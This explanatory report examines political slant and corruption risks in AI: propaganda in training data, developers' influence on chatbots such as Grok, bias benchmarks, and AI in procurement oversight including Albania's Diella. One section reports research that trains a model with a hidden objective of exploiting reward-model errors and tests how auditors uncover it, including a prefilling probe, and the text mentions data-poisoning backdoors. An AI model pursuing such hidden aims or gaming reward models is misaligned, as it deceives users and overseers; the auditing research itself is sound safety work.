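Of the pages that the blocklist missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international-organisation or fact-checking sites. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz*, which argued that sanctions on Russia backfire on Europe. State media also influence outlets that no one would block. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* estimates that when a Russian outlet used a quotation after a state-controlled outlet had used it, the state outlet's use was the cause 24.2% of the time on average, and 24.7% for Radio Echo Moscow.

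LLMs do better because they read the page, but the criteria they apply are still contestable. The *taz* writer may have been right about sanctions, but Tonneau and colleagues recorded only whether a page supported a narrative, not whether the narrative was true. Their coders disagreed roughly a quarter of the time over whether a page supported the claim that Russia's economy can prosper despite sanctions, but only 5% of the time over the claim that Ukraine's army has a Nazi ideology. A developer who deleted everything GPT-5.4 flagged would remove some propaganda, some neutral reporting and some opinions that people in a democracy are entitled to hold.

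Tilde filtered its Russian text in two steps. It first removed sites that the EU or Latvia's media regulator had restricted, including the Pravda network. Bergmanis and colleagues describe this as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what remained, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The second step was Tilde's own decision, and it was crude because it would delete a Russian journalist's criticism of the war along with the state's defence of it.

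The filter may have made the model less slanted, but the benchmarks Tilde used to compare it with other models measure language skills and general knowledge, not slant. A better test would be to train small models with and without the deleted text, then ask both about the war, in Russian and in English. The filter would have removed bias if the gap between the Russian and English answers shrank and no new gap appeared on, say, Russian history. It would only have moved the bias if the filtered model took its view of Russian history from other countries' media instead.

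What a filter removes depends largely on who runs it. Chinese law requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. A developer in Beijing could delete criticism of the Chinese government with the same topic-sorting software that Tilde uses. Filtering out a backdoor doesn't raise this problem, because hardly anyone would defend text that makes a model write gibberish, but it is difficult to find 250 documents among many millions.

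### Provenance records

A provenance record gives each document's source and collection date. With complete records, a developer could remove a network's articles once the network is exposed, and outsiders could see how much of a model's Chinese text came from government websites. Neither is easy now. Two of the five datasets that make up CulturaX lack reliable web addresses, which leaves about a quarter of its Chinese documents without a known source. Commercial developers disclose even less, and Waight's team wants them to disclose more.

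A web address also identifies only the site where the crawler found a text. Stewart describes how the same official phrasing passes through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary web content. The record for a repost would show a harmless-looking blog. Tracing the text to its source would require comparing its wording with known state articles. Waight's team could do this only because they already had collections of those articles.

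A record of data sources doesn't remove any data by itself, even if it is perfect, but it lets critics see which sources the developer's filter dropped and dispute those choices. Tilde has provided part of such a record by naming the datasets it used and describing its filtering steps.

### Balancing sources

A developer can give other sources more weight instead of deleting text. Tilde did this by repeating text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times and giving languages more equal shares at the start and end of training. In a small test, its model made fewer than one error per 100 words of Latvian, while Google's similarly sized Gemma 2 made almost ten. Tilde's model still did reasonably well in larger languages.

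Balancing viewpoints is harder, because a censored press leaves little independent text to repeat. If state-media matches, at 1.64% of the Chinese documents, are 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, Wikipedia makes up about 0.04%. Repeating it 2.5 times would raise its share to about 0.1%. Tilde stopped at 2.5 repetitions because earlier research had found that models become more likely to memorise text after three or four. Adding more ordinary Chinese web pages might not help either, since even those made Llama-2 more favourable to the government. Giving more weight to a language with a controlled press could therefore improve a model's grammar but worsen its political slant.

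A developer could look for Chinese text from Taiwan or from emigrants, but would then have to decide how much of it to include. Giving the Chinese government's view and its critics' view equal space is a political choice, and so is matching their proportions on the web, which the government has influenced.

For false claims, Alyukov and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with reliable reporting. They call for more support for journalism and research, and for search companies to work with news organisations on subjects where good sources are scarce. Their results offer some support for this, since none of the answers about widely debunked claims cited Pravda, but three prompts are too few to show that the debunking was the reason. This approach adds evidence without deleting opinions. Its main limit is speed, because a reporter may need days to check a story that the Pravda network can copy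 across its websites almost immediately.

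## Can a developer's own slant be detected and restrained?

The company that builds an LLM influences its political answers at every stage, from choosing the training text to writing the instructions it receives before each conversation. Outsiders can detect a broad slant by asking a model many questions, though the size they measure depends heavily on the questions and the scoring. They can rarely tell whether the company intended the slant. If someone secretly changes a model's answers on one subject, outsiders may not notice unless the change is clumsy, as it was with xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025.

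### Where a developer's values enter a model

The developer first decides which text the model learns from, as Tilde did when it deleted Russian documents about war and geopolitics. Human ratings usually come next. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict their choices. A common version assumes that

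share of raters who prefer the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^(*s* − *r*))

where *r* and *s* are the scores that the reward model gives the first and second answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that supports a higher minimum wage. Its score will be about 0.4 higher than the other answer's. The developer then trains the LLM to earn high scores, and a model that did nothing else would support the higher minimum wage every time, although 40% of the raters disagreed. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model, which weakens the effect.

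A developer can also write down principles and reward answers that follow them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some the company has used since early 2024. One is that the model should answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which the developer's rules outrank those of a company that builds a product on the model, and the company's rules outrank the user's. Most developers keep their system prompts confidential. They can rewrite them in minutes, whereas retraining a model is slow and expensive.

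Some slant is unintended. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites research in which reward models trained only to prefer true statements still came to lean slightly left. Other slant is openly chosen, as when a company publishes its principles and customers can decide whether to accept them. A third kind is manipulation hidden from users, which may be corrupt, as when an engineer takes a party's money to make a chatbot praise its candidate. As with a biased hiring tool, no one can tell from the output alone whether the slant was intended.

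### Do models share their makers' politics?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from companies in eight countries, including the US, China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. The journal npj Artificial Intelligence has since published the study, according to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026).

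The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, with plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden," rather than asking for its opinions. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They did this in up to six languages per model, then averaged the ratings for figures who shared a political position, such as support for the European Union.

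Ratings varied with both the language a model answered in and the region of its developer. Models were more critical of the West when they answered in Russian, and more favourable to China when they answered in Chinese. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini gave more favourable ratings to figures with progressive views, and Grok to those who supported national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

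The comparison of Gemini with Grok is better evidence of the companies' influence than the comparison of American with Chinese models, which also differ in country and language. But Google and xAI train their models on different text. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so two models could describe someone equally favorably and still get different scores. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. The study therefore shows that models often share their makers' outlook, but not that the makers intended this.

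A later experiment comes closer to separating the training text from the developer's later choices. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, took seven small open models and compared two versions of each. The base version had only learned to predict text, while the chat version had also been through post-training, the stage that includes ratings and principles. The researchers described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and also asked which had acted less justifiably, to make sure that a model wasn't simply choosing the first name. The score is

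ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

so zero is neutral. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15, which is close to neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The preference even extended to invented countries. Qwen's chat version favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, over "Bretherland", which sounds English.

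Post-training moved all three Western companies' models against China and three of the four Chinese companies' models towards it. The exception was 01.AI's Yi. A split of at least six to one would occur by chance about one time in eight, although a test that also counts the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence against chance. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, but when it had to explain its reasoning before choosing, its answers favoured China about as often as they went against it.

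The paper's title is therefore too strong. A base model may have preferences that a multiple-choice test doesn't reveal, and Waight and colleagues had already shown that adding state media to a model's training text can change its answers. Bladon and Bent also say they can't tell whether a slant is deliberate or a side effect of training a model to be, say, helpful or harmless. But their experiment shows that a developer who cleans the training text could still add a slant afterwards. A user couldn't easily remove it, since telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible cut its preference for China by only 56% on one version of the question and 36% on the other.

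### How much slant a test finds

Researchers used to give chatbots political quizzes written for people. Developers now run tests that look more like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic worded in five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

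- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and that charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones. It also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias. That figure understates how often political answers are biased, because most people aren't asking about politics. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

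Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, like those in the White House memo on neutral AI, to check whether a model helps equally well with both requests in a pair. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for its Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt instructing it to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so the setup may have favoured Claude over those two.

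Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, while people in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But two graders can agree on most pairs and still score one model very differently, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports the largest gap for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

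In mid-2026, the Washington Post put about 30 political questions to six chatbots. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", did so in half of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in all the others.

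The Post had told the chatbots to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. The LessWrong post repeated the test on two models and removed these conditions one at a time.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Repeat with the same instructions | About the same | 38.0% |
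| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A 30-word limit leaves a chatbot little room to present a second view. An instruction not to give "the essay" a title also seemed to matter, perhaps because essays usually argue for one side. One of the fringe questions was whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would say no, so a chatbot that answers no isn't showing a left-wing bias. Gemini was the only chatbot to offer an argument for conquest, and the Post's method counts that as balance.

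Scoring matters just as much. Of the 95 GPT-5.5 answers that remained after the fringe questions were removed, only 15.8% omitted right-leaning arguments altogether, but 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left. For Claude Opus 4.8, 29.5% of answers showed such a preference. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which come from the same two developers as the tested models, did the scoring, although the author checked samples by hand. The evidence supports a real but mostly moderate left lean in GPT-5.5 and a smaller one in Claude. A commenter on the post fairly objected to any test that counts arguments, because a model could always mention both sides and still recommend the left-wing policy every time.

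Another approach is to ask users whether a model seems slanted. Harrison (2025) describes Stanford research in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. After a small change to the prompt, users saw many of the models as more neutral and trusted those answers more. Such ratings are useful to a company that wants customers on both the left and the right, but a model could also be rated well for treating a settled fact as an open question.

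### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok answers questions publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network, and Musk has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and had it show its reasoning. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that this revealed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Grok's developer, xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, said Musk wasn't involved and reversed the change. The instruction is close to corruption because it protected the company's owner from criticism. But Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help, and nobody has shown a private motive.

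At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or a television service. Musk has often promoted the same claim. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told reporters that the replies made nearly identical points, so somebody had probably written the answer in advance and mistakenly applied it too widely. Newsday reports that xAI took nearly two days to explain. Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* points out that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee whom the company did not name. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

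The next incident began with a change that xAI did publish. Over the 4 July weekend, it told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if there was good evidence for them. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that users had noticed a rightward shift and linked it to the new instructions. The same day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

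xAI's own explanation blamed different lines. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update had accidentally brought back old instructions for 16 hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the company's account, which mentions a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another line told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so hateful threads drew hateful replies. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the line about causing offence appears nowhere in the history of the prompts that xAI had published. The company updated that public record by hand, and outsiders had no way to know that it was incomplete.

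Publishing the prompts still helped, because outsiders could use Grok's past instructions to recreate its earlier behaviour and measure what each change did. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* describes how the newspaper did this with 41 political questions. In May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July instructions it said the left. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. The test is far better evidence of a developer's influence than Buyl's comparison, because the reporters could vary the instructions themselves.

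The same test showed that prompts are an imprecise way to change a model's slant. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about whether models reliably follow them. They warn that a regulator can control a prompt's text without controlling the model's behaviour. The same risk applies to the US rules on "woke" AI, which allow agencies to ask for system prompts.

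Publication also did little to restrain the people in charge. On 15 July, a week after the Hitler posts, xAI restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. A review process that can stop a rogue employee can't stop an owner who approves the change. Supporters of the power view would expect this. But Musk had chosen the direction openly, so customers who disliked it could at least leave.

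A developer can also move a slant from the prompt into training, where publishing prompts won't reveal it. In June 2025, Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training Grok, and the replies included the claim that second-hand smoke isn't real. When xAI released Grok 4 in July, the model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. In another post that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and so looked for its company's. xAI added a line to the prompt telling the model to rely on independent analysis. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes that the company has disclosed little about its training data or methods.

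A year later, in the Washington Post's test, Grok 4.3 leaned left on many subjects but gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention. That may be right, but the evidence is one subject in a short test, and Grok could have learned the position from posts on X.

### Searching a model for a hidden aim

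An auditor has to search the model itself to find out whether someone planted a slant in training. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with the hidden aim of giving whatever answers it predicted reward models would score highly, including answers that exploited the reward models' errors. One supposed error was giving recipes higher scores when they contained chocolate, so the model might add chocolate where it didn't belong.

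Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that found the aim had access to the model's internals and its training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, much as a journalist or customer would, and did not find it. The teams also differed in their members and methods, so one failure doesn't prove that outsiders can't succeed.

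*AuditBench* (2026) is more encouraging for outsiders. It contains 56 models with planted behaviours, which AI agents investigate using different sets of tools. Some tools examine a model's internal activity, and others use only its inputs and outputs. The agents succeeded most often when a second model helped them generate many varied inputs, which doesn't require access to the internals. One such technique is prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "I was told never to mention", and lets the model continue.

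Ordinary chatbot apps don't let users do this, so an outside auditor would still need some cooperation from the developer. The agents also knew that each model had something to find. An auditor looking for political manipulation in a commercial chatbot wouldn't know whether any existed, and would have to tell it apart from unintended slant. If a developer had made a model lie about one small party, a test of 30 national issues would miss it, and even an auditor who noticed the lie might need the training records to show it was deliberate.

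## Does AI take corruption out of public decisions?

An official who controls a government's software can use it for private gain, much as a company's owner can slant a chatbot's answers. Many governments still hope that AI will make public decisions more honest, because software doesn't gain from taking bribes or favouring relatives. Automation can stop a clerk from selling decisions, but whoever sets the system's rules may then be able to sell them instead. The best evidence so far is for using AI to help human auditors decide which contracts and places to examine.

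### What automation changes

In 1988 the economist Robert Klitgaard summed up the conditions for corruption in a formula:

corruption = monopoly + discretion − accountability

An official has a monopoly if people can't get the service from anyone else, and discretion if he can decide who gets it. Accountability is the likelihood that someone will find out what he did and make him answer for it. Nobody can measure the three in a common unit, so the formula is a checklist rather than a calculation.

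Suppose 20 clerks each decide 500 building permit applications a year. Each clerk has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and a corrupt clerk sells a tenth of his decisions, or 50. On average, the clerks sell 20 × 0.1 × 50 = 100 decisions a year. The city then replaces them with a program that decides all 10,000 applications by fixed rules, which one administrator can change. Suppose he also has a 10% chance of being corrupt and, if corrupt, would sell a tenth of the decisions. The average is still 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 a year.

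The program concentrates the risk, though. There is an 88% chance that at least one clerk is corrupt, but each clerk can sell only 50 decisions. With the program, there is a 10% chance that 1,000 decisions are sold and a 90% chance that none are.

In Klitgaard's terms, the clerks have lost their discretion and the administrator has gained it. Monopoly may have increased too, since applicants could once avoid a corrupt clerk by trying a different counter, but they can't avoid the administrator. Any improvement therefore has to come from accountability. Watching one administrator costs less than watching 20 clerks, and if the city can cut his chance of being corrupt to 2%, the average number of sold decisions falls to 20. The program can also log every change to its rules.

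But automation can also reduce accountability. Transparency International points out that fewer people handle each decision, so fewer can report wrongdoing, and that staff who rely on an algorithm to detect it may lose the skill to do so themselves. Administrators never meet the people they harm, and they can blame a system that few others understand. Behavioural research suggests that distance and deniability both make people more willing to cheat, whether they are officials or ordinary users.

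### Three forms of corrupt AI

Most of the examples that Transparency International gives of its three forms of corrupt AI are hypothetical.

- **Designed for abuse.** The fake videos that a politician might commission of a rival belong here. The example is hypothetical, though people have already used AI tools to spread disinformation during elections.
- **Tampering with code or data.** An insider could alter a procurement system to steer contracts to cronies, or alter a fraud detector so that it overlooks a well-connected firm. This is also hypothetical.
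- **Exploiting a sound system.** A doctor could change a few pixels in a picture of a harmless mole, so that an image-recognition system calls it cancer, and then charge for expensive treatment. Transparency International insists that such concerns "are not hypothetical", but its evidence is a publication that warned of the danger, not a doctor who did it. Officials who turned the Pegasus spyware on journalists are a real example of this kind of abuse, if not clearly one of AI.

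Anti-corruption systems can themselves be used corruptly. China's Zero Trust project compares 150 databases, including officials' bank statements, property transfers and private purchases, to find signs of corruption in a public workforce of more than 60 million. Transparency International warns that whoever controls such a system could use it for private or political ends. For example, a party boss could investigate flagged rivals and ignore flagged allies. Each case he brought might be sound, so an audit of the system's accuracy would not reveal the abuse.

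### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government launched Diella, a chatbot, in January 2025 to help people use e-Albania, the state's website for public services. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the promised role as independently assessing every bid for a state contract. Rama said Diella would help make Albania a country where public tenders were "100% free of corruption".

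Rama had good reason to start with procurement. Contracts for roads, hospitals and energy projects have led to many allegations of kickbacks, and the European Commission has repeatedly called corruption in procurement a major obstacle to Albania's joining the EU, according to the Tirana Times. Rama has also said it is hard to be completely fair in "a country of cousins", according to *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times report from January 2026.

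The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with Microsoft. The Swiss journalist Nicole Anliker notes that the agency reports directly to the prime minister. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had AKSHI's director and deputy director placed under house arrest. According to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025), prosecutors suspect that a criminal group chose the winners of AKSHI tenders in advance and used threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their appeals. They also accuse businessmen of issuing false invoices and taking part in tenders only for show.

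IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) gives further details from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors say officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen tenders. The agency's director and deputy director face charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. Two owners of technology companies also face charges. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

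These allegations are unproven, and as of August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone. The Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that a businessman whom prosecutors consider a leader of the scheme was arrested late that month. According to fax.al's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*, the former director was still under accusation in early November and had to report regularly to prosecutors. Fax.al also reports that the accused asked the High Court in September to release their assets.

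Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. It has played a much smaller part in awarding contracts than its title suggests. In practice, it has helped people apply for documents and services online. In August 2026, IntelliNews noted that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. A month later, the economy minister said she aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

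According to the New York Times summary, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations found in December 2025 that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. This more favourable assessment is hard to reconcile with the government's own timetable.

### What the Albanian case can show

The case is evidence about the people who control an anti-corruption system, not about how well the system works. If the charges are true, AKSHI, the agency that built and ran Diella, was rigging its own contracts while the prime minister presented Diella as a way to stop such rigging. In that case, AKSHI's staff could not have been trusted to supervise themselves, however good their software was.

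Bid-scoring software can also miss methods like those alleged here. Even a program that scores bids perfectly has no record of a threat against a losing bidder. A different program might have flagged that one company had withdrawn an unusual number of appeals, but someone outside AKSHI would have had to run it and investigate the result. A special prosecution unit that Albania set up in 2019 brought the case.

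No public evidence connects the chatbot Diella with the alleged scheme, although Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Albania has also hardly begun trying to make tenders more honest with AI, so the case doesn't show that AI can't do this.

Rama described the next stage in a November 2026 speech, published by the government's Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Companies would no longer have to collect paperwork, because Diella would assemble a file on each bidder from more than 40 public registers. Diella would also oversee the technical specifications, price ceilings and evaluation of bids, but people would make the final decisions. A new body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator,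 would handle purchases for the ministries and other public bodies.

This plan would take discretion from officials in individual ministries, who can currently write a specification that only a friend's company meets. But it would increase monopoly at the centre, because anyone who could alter Diella's standard specifications might favour the same supplier in every ministry at once. Accountability therefore matters more under the new system. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens, "something no algorithm can be". The government has so far offered little accountability beyond a promise that Diella's decisions will be auditable. After the appointment, DW reported that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision.

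Albania has reported some progress. Rama said that contracts awarded without an open competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. These are the government's figures, and Diella didn't produce the improvement because it wasn't yet evaluating bids. A rigged tender with two sham bidders would also count as competitive in these figures, a problem the AKSHI case makes obvious.

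### Tools that help auditors

*Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption* (Resimić 2025), an evidence review for the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre and Transparency International, found that AI's ability to prevent corruption has been tested most in two areas: predicting where public money is at risk, and simplifying services so that people have less reason to pay a bribe. Diella's original job as a chatbot belongs to the second. Someone who can get a certificate online doesn't have to deal with a clerk who might ask for money, so Diella may have reduced petty corruption as a chatbot even if it has achieved nothing as a minister. To find out, the government would have to compare how often people paid bribes for the same documents before and after the service moved online.

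Resimić sees immediate value in using AI for dull tasks, such as turning PDFs into spreadsheets and extracting names from thousands of contracts. This gives investigators more time and leaves them in charge. Other tools look for signs of corruption. The EU's anti-fraud office has searched emails for suspicious patterns, and Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General, which audits federal spending, built a bot called Alice to check procurement. In the Philippines, a project called Kalsada used machine learning to map roads and assess their quality. A bad road may mean that somebody stole the materials, and inspectors previously had to dig it up to find out.

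The economists Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a model to predict corruption in Brazilian municipalities from their budgets, using the results of past government audits as labels. In a simulation, auditors who followed the model's predictions found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as auditors who chose the same number at random.

The labels were also unusually good because Brazil had chosen municipalities for audit by lottery, so the records didn't simply reflect where auditors already suspected trouble. Resimić warns that if investigators have caught only some kinds of corruption, a model trained on their cases will get better at finding those kinds and continue to miss the rest. If the government let the model choose every audit, it would lose the advantage of the lottery, and a mayor rated as low-risk could steal with little fear of an audit. The government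 could avoid both problems by continuing to choose some municipalities at random.

Software can also find companies that secretly agree on their bids. Martin Huber and David Imhof, whose work Resimić cites, plotted pairs of companies' bids as images and trained an image-recognition model to tell collusion from competition. The model was right about 90% of the time on Japanese and Swiss data it hadn't seen in training. It did worse when trained on one country's data and tested on the other's, so a government that buys such a tool from abroad should test it on local tenders first.

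A tool that is 90% accurate still doesn't provide enough evidence to convict anyone. Suppose that 500 of a country's 10,000 tenders are rigged, and the tool correctly classifies 90% of the rigged tenders and 90% of the honest ones. It flags 450 rigged tenders and 950 honest ones, so only about a third of its flags are correct. This would greatly help an auditor, who would find about one rigged tender in every three checked instead of one in 20. But if officials automatically excluded every flagged company, they would punish more honest companies than dishonest ones.

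Apparent faults in an AI tool that the UK's Serious Fraud Office used in its investigations have led people to question past convictions on procedural grounds. Resimić concludes that agencies should test such tools rigorously before using them.

These results concern detection, and none shows that an AI tool reduced corruption in a country. Resimić notes that bidders who learn which signs trigger a warning can change their behaviour to avoid it. If a tool flags tenders with a single bidder, for example, a company can pay a friend to submit a second, more expensive bid. The government's statistics then improve, but the corruption has moved to a form that the tool doesn't measure.

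### Does it matter who runs the tool?

Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool (AI-ACT)*, argue that tools run by governments have different strengths and risks from tools run by citizens and journalists. The clearest difference is access to data. Brazil's Comptroller General has used undisclosed government records to calculate corruption scores for individuals. Citizens and journalists have to rely on published government data, leaks, and reports from the public.

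Leaks may reveal private information about people who have done nothing wrong, and anonymous reports can be false. The Indian website I Paid a Bribe, which has collected more than 197,000 anonymous reports, protects innocent officials by not letting people identify the official concerned. As a result, the reports are more useful for finding a corrupt office than a corrupt person.

Government tools carry a greater risk of abuse by those in power. Journalists can make a false accusation, but they can't use a secret score to block an official's promotion. A government can, and it can also ignore a correct warning about an ally. The Albanian case supports this part of the argument, since AKSHI built an anti-corruption system while corruption was allegedly widespread within AKSHI itself.

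Citizens' anti-corruption tools can depend on the government they monitor. In Ukraine, the portal Dozorro uses AI to find tenders with a high risk of corruption and tells the public about them, but it relies on the government publishing its tenders on a separate portal, ProZorro. A government that disliked the warnings could publish less. Such tools may therefore be least effective under the governments that most need monitoring.

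Both kinds of tool can also learn from biased records. Köbis and colleagues give the example of MARA, a Brazilian project that predicts individuals' risk of corruption from past convictions. MARA would repeat any bias in whom prosecutors chose to charge. Giving the tool to journalists wouldn't correct this. A tool trained on newspaper reports, as one Spanish model was, would tend to miss corruption in places with few reporters.

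If the operators publish the warning signs the tool looks for, bidders can learn to avoid them, but if a government keeps the signs secret, the officials who know them can sell that information. One compromise would be to publish the tool's past warnings and what investigators did about each one, but keep the current criteria confidential and let an outside body inspect them.

No matter who runs a tool, somebody has to act on its warnings. An experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken, which didn't involve AI, suggests how much this matters. He studied more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages and compared what each village had spent with engineers' estimates of what the road should have cost. Where the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, the share of spending that went missing fell by 8 percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects had little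 effect on average.

This favours government-run checks, but in Indonesia the central government sent auditors to check villages, not itself. When the suspects run a national agency under the prime minister, they may also control a government tool, so outsiders have more reason to run their own. Outsiders would still depend on prosecutors who are free to investigate the government, because a citizens' group can publish a warning about a tender but can't search an office or freeze a bank account.

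## Do safeguards stop misuse or send it elsewhere?

Users can do harm with an AI system even if its developer built it honestly and it treats every group alike. A chatbot that writes good letters for everyone will also write them for scammers. Developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse harmful requests, restricting features and banning accounts. Some blocked users rephrase the request, open another account or switch to a different model. Misuse can still fall overall, because not everyone does this and the alternatives may work less well.

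### Why people cheat more through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how people behave when a machine can cheat for them. Each participant saw the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

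| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

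Participants who cheated by giving the program rules had to spell out the lie, for instance by telling it to report a 6 whenever the die showed a 1. With the dial, they could ask for profit and let the program misreport the rolls. The researchers think people cheat more when they can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

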